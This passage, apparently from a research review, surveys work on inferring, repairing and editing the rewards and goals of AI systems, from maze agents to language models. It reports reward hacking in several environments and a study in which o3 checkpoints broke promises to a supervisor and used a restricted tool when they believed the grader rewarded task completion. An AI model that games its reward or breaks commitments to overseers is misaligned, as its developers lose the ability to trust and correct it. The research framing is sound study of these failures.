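Later work has therefore concentrated on the training situations. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a decision-tree policy in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. The fault was visible in the tree, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the surrounding lava moved. A later policy coped with random layouts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal if layouts exposing it are rare. It studies methods that pick the layouts where the agent falls furthest short of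 the best possible return. As long as the agent ignores the true goal, these will include layouts where the true and wrong goals lead to different places.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested what happens when the reward is changed and the same agent is trained again. Each agent first learned to reach an object of one color and shape, such as a red diamond, in small mazes. The researchers then copied these agents and trained the copies for another 3 million steps to reach a different object. This gave 108 agents, including those trained on only one goal. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colors or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

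For each agent, Brown and Young inferred a reward by fitting a score to every object with the Bradley-Terry formula. In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, but not simply for the latest goal. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when they no longer earned any reward. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the goals could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

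Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training adjusts a few hidden values only as far as the current goal requires. In a simplified version, an agent gives each color and shape a value, and reliably pursues an object when its two values add up to 2. Training on a red diamond raises the values of red and diamonds from 0 to 1. Somebody then changes the reward so that only red crosses count. Red is already worth 1 and crosses are worth 0, so the total is 1 too low and training raises each by 0.5. The agent now pursues red crosses, as intended. But it still values diamonds at 1 and crosses at only 0.5, so it chooses a black diamond over a black cross.

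A new agent trained only on red crosses would value crosses at 1 and diamonds at 0. Retraining an existing system on a corrected reward can therefore give a different result from training a new one, even if both do equally well in training. The experiment used small networks in simple mazes, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models. But it shows that a system's preferences can depend on more than the last reward it trained on.

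### Training a language model on an inferred reward

The most direct test of whether an inferred reward can train a language model is in *The Alignment Auditor*, by Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025). They trained a copy of a base model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then treated this copy as an expert whose reward they did not know, and tried to infer the reward from its outputs.

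For each prompt, they paired the expert's continuation with the base model's. They assumed a linear reward, θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is the network's numerical representation of the output o. They then applied the Bradley-Terry formula, treating the expert's continuation as preferred.

Many values of θ fit such data, so the researchers calculated a *posterior*, a probability distribution over all of them. It starts as a bell curve centered on zero for every weight, and each pair of outputs shifts probability toward weights that make the preferred output score higher. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so they approximated it with a separate bell curve for each weight. They divided the data into five rounds and used the result of each round as the starting point for the next. The curves became narrower with each round.

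The researchers then trained the original base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the average reward from each round. The model trained on the first-round estimate learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward while failing at the task. Training was unstable, and the model ended up more toxic than those trained on later estimates. From the second round on, the models wrote fluent text on the prompt's topic, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward.

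An ordinary accuracy check might not have revealed the danger. In a separate comparison, one round of inference identified the expert's output in 76.0% of pairs and five rounds in 75.2%, although the posterior was far narrower after five. A narrow posterior is not always reliable, since more data will narrow it around a wrong answer if no linear reward describes what the expert learned. The method does help show where an estimate is unreliable. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the spread of possible rewards identified the affected outputs much better than the toxicity score did.

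The experiment was an easier case than steering an unfamiliar system because the true reward was known and simple. It was a single classifier's score with its sign reversed, so the researchers could check every estimate against it. An auditor of a commercial model could not do this, and would not know in advance that the second round was good enough and the first was not. Bou and colleagues also tried to infer rewards for helpfulness, which is less clear-cut, and picked the expert's output in about 73% of pairs.

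The researchers also did not edit anything. They inferred the expert's reward and gave it to the base model, so the experiment shows that an inferred reward can reproduce a behavior in a second model, but not that changing the inferred reward and retraining the expert would change the expert as predicted.

### Repairing a reward that somebody wrote

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, do make a correction and then train on it. They start with a proxy, a reward that a person wrote and that leaves out something important, and add a correction g:

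r = proxy + g

The correction is a neural network that can change the reward for any single step. Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) fits this network in rounds. Each round trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its runs with those of a *reference policy*, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A rater chooses the better run of each pair, and PBRR refits the network to all the choices made so far.

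They tested the method in four simulated environments in which earlier researchers had observed reward hacking.

| Environment | Problem with the proxy | What a policy trained on it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Insulin for diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
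| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars cannot join |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Stays at a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

The loss that determines g has three parts:

- The first is the usual preference loss, which falls as proxy + g makes the rater's choices more probable.
- The second is λ₁ times the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², over pairs of runs that the proxy already ranked correctly. It discourages changes where the proxy was right.
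- The third is λ₂ times the average of g(preferred run)², over pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly. It discourages changes to the better run.

Suppose the proxy gives the sprinkler run 50 points and the reference run 3, but the rater prefers the reference run. The correction could match this preference by taking at least 47 points from the sprinkler run or by adding them to the reference run. The third part of the loss favors taking them from the sprinkler run. The difference matters because the reference policy in this environment waters only three of the tomatoes. When the researchers used the preference loss alone, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, and the trained policy copied it instead of watering the rest. As the rater's choices accumulate, λ₁ and λ₂ shrink, so the data can eventually outweigh both assumptions.

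After two rounds, policies trained on the repaired reward did better than those from every rival method in three environments and matched the best rival in traffic control. At the end of training, no rival did better in any environment. The main results average three runs with different random seeds. The researchers later added six more seeds, mostly for fewer rounds. With these, the advantage over every rival was statistically significant at some point in all environments except traffic control.

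A computer, rather than human raters, generated the preferences from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, with 361 per round in the tomato environment and 6,241 per round in the pandemic environment. Real raters' mistakes would be less regular, and few people would compare thousands of pandemic runs. Even in the tomato environment, doubling the noise in the simulated choices made the results worse.

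The rival methods' performance often rose and then fell as they collected more preferences, because small changes in the reward caused large changes in the policy's behavior. After 1,800 comparisons, one method that learned the reward from scratch had correctly inferred that raters prefer runs that visit more tomatoes. It rewarded every step onto a tomato square, so the agent kept returning to a single tomato. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues identify this as mistaking a means for an end.

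New policies trained on the repaired rewards with different random seeds also reached nearly the best possible performance in the pandemic, insulin and traffic environments. Training for longer than during the repair improved the pandemic policy and did not harm the traffic policy, but it eventually made the insulin policy worse. This is probably because the comparisons covered only what policies did during the repair, and longer training led to other behavior that the reward still overrated. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. Nobody knows beforehand how much longer a policy can train before the repaired reward becomes unreliable.

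The paper also proves that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free preferences of a particular kind, and it does not show that the policy is optimal. If the current policy's run is preferred to the reference run, and the proxy already ranked the two correctly, the comparison does not prompt further changes, even if a third option is better than both. In practice, the method worked about as well with a random reference policy, although the guarantee is weak in that case. It failed in the tomato environment when the starting reward was random, so it needs a starting reward that is roughly right.

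These results are the best evidence that correcting a reward can change behavior as intended, but they come from repeatedly training a policy and observing its behavior, not from calculating g in advance and finding that it worked the first time. The editors also knew the proxy exactly because they had chosen it, so they avoided the errors of scale that arise when someone adds a correction to a reward they have only inferred.

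PBRR also didn't have to change the behavior of a policy that had already learned to exploit its reward. In three environments, each round of training started from the reference policy's weights. In the tomato environment, it started from random weights, because the flawed proxy reward led to reward hacking from there but not from the reference policy's weights. Brown and Young's results suggest that a policy which had already learned to visit the sprinkler might keep some tendency to do so.

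### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

A trained network need not represent its reward, but some language models reason about how they are being graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in use. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model can cheat out of habit without considering its grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it thinks good behavior earns the reward.

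As long as the grader rewards what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one do the same things. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, therefore gave models false beliefs that separated the two. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, and trained two copies of a model on them. In one copy's documents the grader rewards some feature *f* and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The measure is

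gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers it − rate of *f* when the other authority prefers it

The contrast is necessary because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users share it. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognize that it was being tested.

To check the method, they trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please either users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the authority it had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

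The main results come from versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, with no safety training. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but cannot finish its task without it. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in preference between the grader and other authorities also tended to grow during training, while preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

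These numbers apply to particular kinds of task and to models that OpenAI had not finished training. The researchers also cannot rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favored one authority. Signs of attention to graders have also appeared outside o3. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In that report, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the sampled training episodes.

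### Correcting the reward of a reward-seeking model

Suppose a developer finds that the grader has been rewarding broken promises, corrects the grader, and trains the late version of o3 again. The model could start to value keeping its promises, or it could learn that graders now reward honesty and otherwise stay the same. Either way, it would keep its promises in training and earn full reward, so training would not favor the first outcome over the second.

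The difference shows when the model thinks that the old grader is back. As an illustration, let *p* be the share of situations in which the model believes that finishing the task is what counts, and assume that beliefs acquired in retraining have the same effect as beliefs acquired from documents. The two versions then break promises at these rates:

- late version: 9% + 78% × *p*
- early version: 24% + 16% × *p*

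If the correction convinces the model everywhere, *p* is 0 and the late version is more honest. If it convinces the model in only half of situations, the late version breaks 48% of its promises and the early version breaks 32%. The late version is more honest only if *p* is below about 24%. A correction may therefore look most successful in the model that depends on it most, especially if the developer tests the model in situations that resemble training.

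Højmark and colleagues mention some evidence for this concern from a 2025 study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues. In that study, training against misbehavior carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Højmark and colleagues also warn that rewarding a model for cheating can make it behave worse elsewhere, though changing the training prompt to permit the cheating (inoculation prompting) can partly prevent this.

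Reward-seeking also makes some corrections easier. In the promise test, the documents changed the model's behavior without any change to a reward. A developer who has corrected a grader could describe the new grader to the model, and a reward-seeking model might start to comply before it had earned any reward under the new rule. But its compliance would depend on its belief about the grader, so a document or prompt that describes a different grader could reverse it.

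Anyone testing a correction on such a model should therefore vary both the task and what the model believes about its grader. If the model keeps promises only when it expects someone to reward honesty, the correction has changed its beliefs but not its preferences.

### Keeping the reward separate from the model

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to make rewards easier to correct by keeping them separate from the systems trained on them. They argue that current methods waste effort because what they learn about safety ends up in the weights of one model, where nobody can inspect or reuse it. They propose learning a reward directly from expert data, without training a policy at the same time, and then maintaining it much as engineers maintain software. Automated attackers would look for situations that the reward scores wrongly, experts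 would approve patches, and every patch would have to pass tests against known good behavior.

This is a proposal illustrated with a toy example, and Malomgré and Simoens concede its main difficulty. Methods that compare each new case with stored examples are easy to correct locally but work poorly on complex data. Deep networks handle complex data better, but changing one judgment can make others worse. The researchers suggest combining the two approaches or assembling a reward from small modules.

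Even if a reward can be edited perfectly, an edit steers the system only if it changes the policy, and the proposed tests check only the reward's scores. To guide exploration without altering the main task, Malomgré and Simoens would add their reward as potential shaping, which prevents steering because no patch to the reward could change which policy is best. For systems whose existing policy is unsafe, they propose to apply the reward as a penalty, and a patch to the penalty could change which policy is best.

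Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built and tested a small reward of this kind. It describes each answer by eight numbers, including its length, its mix of topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to tell expert answers from the model's own. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to "expert". Anyone can read the classifier's 44 weights and see how much length, for example, affects the reward.

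The researchers used this reward in two ways. In the first, which requires no training, the model writes 16 answers and the researchers use the reward to pick one. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred the picked answer to a random one 58.2% of the time. The benefit was modest even though the classifier was good at recognizing expert answers, scoring a random expert answer above a random model answer 83% of the time for adult users and 91% for children. Distinguishing expert answers from the model's is a different task from distinguishing among the model's own answers, and the 16 answers were often similar.

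The second way, training on the reward, had a larger effect. A model trained to imitate the expert answers beat the original model 79.0% of the time, and further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. Training the imitating model directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered its win rate to 73.8%, so how the classifier combined the features mattered.

The reward also had to change during training. As the policy changes, the features that used to distinguish it from the experts stop doing so, so Wiliński and colleagues refit the classifier throughout training. A developer who lowered the weight for length by hand would have to keep it fixed, or the next refit might restore it. This conflicts with the idea of a durable reward that developers can reuse across models, at least for rewards that work by comparing experts with the current policy.

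Using the reward to pick from several answers avoids this problem because an edited reward takes effect with the next answer, much as it does when the robot arm replans. But the arm's planner can search every path the arm is able to follow, while this method can only pick from the answers the model has written. If all 16 answers mention goblins, the chosen one will too, even with a penalty for goblins.

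## Changing goals inside a trained network

Retraining is slow, and its result is hard to predict. If a network stored its goal in one identifiable place, someone could overwrite the goal without changing the rest of the network. The change would take effect at the next decision, as it does when the robot arm replans. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed doing this to advanced AI systems and called it "retargeting the search".

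In this proposal, researchers first find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. They then find the process inside the network that searches for ways to reach a goal. Finally, they rewire that process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to satisfy the chosen concept.

### What the network must be like

Wentworth assumes that the network has a concept matching what people want, and that it has developed a general-purpose search that also works for other goals. Both assumptions may hold only approximately. People might have to build the target from the network's own concepts, and they might have to repeat the edit during training, while the search is still forming. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* (2024) separates the problem of knowing which goal to install from that of knowing how the network encodes it.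 Wentworth's proposal addresses only the encoding problem, and Wentworth does not think it is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, critics question how much changing the goal of a network's search would achieve. One gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with shortcuts for judging which moves are likely to win. If somebody told it to maximize the number of pawns it ever has, the search would still run, but the shortcuts and stored endgames would be useless. Another critic imagines a network that generates ten plans and picks the best. Most of the work goes into generating the plans, so changing how the network picks would achieve little. Choosing among 16 answers has the same limitation if all of them mention goblins.

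Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings rather than the goal. Straight-line distance, for example, helps in finding a route to any point in a maze. People also switch between very different tasks at work, which suggests that they have a search that can take new targets. A search may call smaller searches for subproblems, but only the outermost one needs a new target because it sets the targets of the others.

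A goal edit can work only if the network runs a search that reads its target from somewhere in the network, and if most of the network's skill is useful for other targets. Researchers have looked for this in small game-playing networks.

### A search for goals in Craftax

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tested the idea in Craftax, a two-dimensional game that resembles Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and earns rewards for achievements. Many achievements depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author expected such a game to encourage a general search that could serve many subgoals. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had about 5 million weights and trained for a billion steps.

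The author first looked for goals in the agent's *activations*, the numbers a network computes while it runs. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from these numbers. The author trained probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with.

The probes were accurate, but so were probes given only the game's raw observations. The agent's next step is usually obvious from what it sees and carries, so an accurate probe is not evidence that the agent represents a goal. Adding the probes' learned directions to the agent's activations did not make it pursue other goals. As with the explanations of reward models, a feature that predicts a choice does not necessarily affect it. The agent may still represent goals in a form that linear probes cannot detect, or represent goals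 other than these four.

The second approach changed weights instead. The author made copies of the agent and trained each for another 50 million steps on one of 12 new rewards, with a strong penalty for changing the weights. One copy was rewarded only for killing cows, for example, and others only for making torches, mining iron or placing stone on lava. For each copy, the author then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new reward.

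When training on one reward was repeated with five random seeds, many of the same weights changed most each time, so the selection was not arbitrary. The sets for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons also overlapped considerably, as expected for tasks that need similar skills. Transplanting the sets for two goals together, and averaging any weights they shared, produced an agent that mostly pursued both.

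The author concludes that the agent has goal-specific reflexes and no general slot where a goal could be written. On this reading, training on coal strengthens habits that already helped the agent gather coal. A rival reading, which the author considers plausible, is that the transplanted weights evaluate how much each action serves a particular goal, and that the transplant gives one of these evaluations more influence. Both readings predict that the agent will gather more coal, so its returns cannot be used to distinguish them. To test them, one could place coal where the agent's usual habits would not take it. An agent that evaluates where its actions lead should do better there than one with stronger reflexes.

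Either way, the transplant has causal validity for the goals tested, because the agent did what earned the new reward. Its weakness is feasibility, because finding the right weights requires first training a copy on the wanted reward, and that copy could be used instead. The experiment does not show how to instill a goal that no copy has trained on, and all 12 goals were things the original agent already did for reward or as a means to something else. The author suggests that language models may be easier to redirect because they have learned about far more goals. The experiment measured only how well the agent did on the new rewards, not what happened to the rest of its behavior.

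### Moving the cheese from inside the network

An earlier experiment found something that looked more like a goal slot. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right, much as the coin-collecting agent ran to the end of the level. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese from where the two routes divide, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

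About halfway through this network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, with 16 × 16 numbers each. The researchers found 11 channels whose values were high where the cheese was. They replaced these channels with values from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action at the fork changed. It changed in 40% of mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze.

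The researchers measured how well they could redirect the agent by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step on the way to a target square. Averaged over every square in a set of mazes, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. These are per-step probabilities, not success rates for whole paths. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.647 completes a ten-step path without a detour about 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 it does so about 2.6% of the time. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were the hardest targets.

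Moving the actual cheese redirected the agent better than any of these edits. The researchers conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found. Intervening on the input affects all of these at once, without anyone having to locate them.

Mini and colleagues also calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. A vector that works in one direction therefore cannot be assumed to have the opposite effect when reversed.

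It is also doubtful that these edits change the agent's goal. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese vector had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The edit may therefore have removed the information that cheese was in that place, while leaving the agent's attraction to cheese unchanged. This would explain why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the first maze.

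*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extended this work to a game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, and then a gem. In a test maze without locks, the agent could go straight to any of them, but it took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. In an earlier layer, adding 0.3 sent it to the red key 75% of the time.

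The author found these values by trying a range of them, and reports that it is hard to predict which value will send the agent to which object. The best explanation so far is that strongly negative activations mark places the agent still has to visit, and rise toward zero as it collects the keys. Adding a constant makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. On this account, the edit again changes what the network represents about its situation. Setting the activations to zero in chosen regions always kept the agent out of those regions, whichever object they contained. The author cautions that large offsets push the network into unusual states, where they may work through a mechanism it does not normally use.

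### Networks that plan

The Craftax agent may have had no search to retarget. Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, is a better test because boxes cannot be pulled and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a network trained on Sokoban plans ahead. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes on the raw observation, so the network had computed information that was not obvious from the board alone.

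The researchers then built puzzles with a short and a long route, and used the probes' directions to edit the agent's plan. At every step, they marked the short route as one the agent would never take. They also marked the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. Edits in the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Edits of similar size based on untrained probes succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time.

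Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found where a network trained to solve Sokoban puzzles stores its plan. Certain channels each represent a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will move in that direction from there. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and retracts them when they run into an obstacle. Erasing the values that 59 of these channels carried from one step to the next cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The researchers also strengthened the planning by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. After this change, the network solved a 40 × 40 puzzle, although it had trained on 10 × 10 boards.

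These edits have good causal validity, because the agent usually took the route the researchers had predicted from their account of the network. But the edits changed only the route, and the agent's goal was still to get the boxes onto the targets. The network finds the targets on the board and starts its search from them, so moving the targets, which is an input intervention, can change where the boxes go. A network can therefore satisfy much of Wentworth's second assumption without having a separate place for its goal.

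### Editing a language model's ethical choices

Language models can at least express a huge range of goals. *Model editing* began as a way to correct single facts in such models without retraining them. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, applied it to ethical behavior. An edit takes a scenario and replaces the model's response with another. In one scenario, for example, a student discusses a group project with teammates and can either share the credit or exaggerate their own part. If *f* is the original model and *f*\* the edited one, the aim is to

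minimize the error of *f*\* on the edited scenarios, subject to *f*\*(x) = *f*(x) for every other input x

The researchers compared three main methods. ROME locates the weights that store an association and changes them. FT-M retrains a small selected part of the network. In-context editing puts the desired behavior into the prompt, so it is an input intervention. They tested these methods on 1,001 moral scenarios with nine open-weight models, and also tested in-context editing on 20 commercial models.

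ROME and FT-M reliably changed the response to the edited scenario, toward either better or worse conduct, while in-context editing was less consistent. With commercial models, in-context editing was much better at producing good conduct than bad, and harmful edits were less effective on newer models. ROME and FT-M require access to the weights, so most users of commercial models can feasibly edit only the prompt.

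A single edit also changed how the models responded to other moral scenarios. Huang and colleagues present this partly as a capability, since one edit can make a model more ethical or less ethical in general. But it is a failure by their own formula, which requires responses outside the edited scenario to stay the same. Scenarios about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, while those about duties were more resistant. A developer who wanted to correct one response would have to recheck many others.

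The usual checks would not have revealed this. An edited Llama-3-8B scored within 1.2 percentage points of the original on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers describe this as a low level of side effects, but it shows only that the side effects were not in the areas these tests cover. Their own tests were also limited, because they recorded the models' text answers and not what the models did as agents with real tasks.

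### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations each time the model runs. The usual method collects activations from prompts that express a behavior, such as concision, and from prompts that suppress it, and subtracts one average from the other. This gives a direction *v*, which the operator adds to the activations *h* at one layer for every token:

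h′ = h + α n v

Here *n* adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer, and α sets the strength of the edit. Setting α to zero restores the original model, so an operator can undo it immediately.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering one behavior changes others. They listed 67 behaviors, from thoroughness to refusing requests, and tested three fairly small models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B). For each behavior, they found the range of steering strengths at which the model still wrote normal text. They then steered at five strengths within that range, generating four answers to each of up to 96 prompts. Another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

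Steering reliably produced the intended change in only 52 of the 67 behaviors in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. When it worked, it usually changed many other behaviors too. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 for each behavior steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

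About 64% of the variation in these effects followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse. Steering for initiative, for example, also tends to produce longer explanations and less concise answers. An operator who steers for one trait therefore changes others too, just as the loan applicant who raises their salary also raises their balance.

Steering toward one behavior often affected a second behavior when steering toward the second did not affect the first, and sometimes the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. This rules out a common safety check, which treats a wide angle between two steering directions as a sign of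 little interference. The angle is the same whichever behavior is steered, so it cannot predict side effects that differ between the two. The best measure of this kind explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A steering direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not indicate how much it would affect refusals.

Ong and colleagues therefore represent each behavior in two ways. The steering direction *v* describes how to produce the behavior, and a linear probe *r* describes how to recognize it in the activations a few layers later. A matrix W, fitted to ordinary text, estimates how a change at the first layer appears at the second. The forecast effect of steering A on behavior B is

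(W v_A) · r_B

A made-up example with two activations shows how the signs can differ. Let W leave everything unchanged, let thoroughness have *v* = (1, 0) and *r* = (1, −0.5), and let disclosing uncertainty have *v* = (0, 1) and *r* = (0.5, 1). Steering either behavior raises its own score by 1. Steering thoroughness changes disclosure by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, while steering disclosure changes thoroughness by 0 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The usual check would show no interference because the two steering directions are at right angles.

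The method correctly predicted whether steering would increase or reduce the behavior 68% to 78% of the time for the tenth of side effects it forecast to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecasts needed at most about 2,000 ordinary answers per model, whereas measuring the side effects took about 128,000 steered ones. But the forecasts do not give the size of an effect, and their ranking of the side effects correlated with the measured ranking at only 0.27 to 0.39. Two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 or better, so measurement noise does not explain most of the shortfall.

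An operator could use such forecasts to decide what to test first, but they cannot replace the tests, because the predicted direction was wrong in roughly a quarter of the flagged cases. The measurements also depend on the model that did the scoring. A second model's scores largely matched the first's, but human raters who did not know which answers were steered reproduced the first model's ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviors they checked.

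## Inferring and rewriting the preferences of language models

Activation steering changes one trait at a time, and its side effects are hard to forecast. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed the more ambitious plan of working out how a language model ranks possible states of the world and then training it to rank them differently. They argue that if models have values of their own, changing those values could control behavior more directly than training on acceptable outputs.

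### From pairwise choices to utilities

The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, asked which one they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model that is close to indifferent often picks the same letter whichever outcome it stands for.

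They then gave each outcome a *utility*, a score that plays the role of an inferred reward. Their formula resembles the Bradley-Terry model but lets an outcome's score vary from one choice to the next:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes' average utilities differ by 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time when both variances are 0.5, and 69% of the time when both are 2.

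The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Larger models also assigned a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the utilities from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. They call this direct evidence that models represent utilities internally. But the probes on the Craftax agent were also accurate, and adding their directions to the activations did not redirect the agent. Mazeika and colleagues left experiments that add probe directions to activations for later work.

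The researchers came closest to observing behavior when they let models answer in their own words. They asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a museum fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities do not depend entirely on the "A" or "B" answer format, though the models still only described what they would do.

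Some of the inferred preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the researchers note that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve for each country, utility = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. Because the curve is logarithmic, modest gaps in utility become large ratios. If a is 0.5 for two countries, a gap of 1.15 points for equal numbers of lives means that ten lives from one country count as much as one life from the other.

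### Training a model toward a citizen assembly

Mazeika and colleagues call their method of changing these preferences *utility control*. They aimed to match the views of a citizen assembly, a group of people picked by lot to deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model. For each question, the model role-played six citizens, with ages, jobs, incomes and other details drawn from US census data and political parties assigned at random. Each simulated citizen voted for one of the two outcomes.

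The researchers then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on these votes. If *p* is the share of citizens who chose outcome A, the training minimizes

−p log P(A) − (1 − p) log P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the model's probabilities of giving each answer. This is lowest when P(A) equals *p*, so if four of six citizens choose A, the model learns to choose it two-thirds of the time. A further term penalizes changes in the model's activations on ordinary instructions, to preserve its other abilities.

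Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% of 2,550 test questions, which removed about two-thirds of the disagreements. Every question paired two of the same 373 outcomes, and the researchers trained on 10,196 questions, so an average outcome appeared in about 55 of them. The test therefore mainly shows that the new ranking extends to new pairings of outcomes from the training questions. A plot of the model's preferences among US policies also showed less political bias, but those preferences came from forced choices too.

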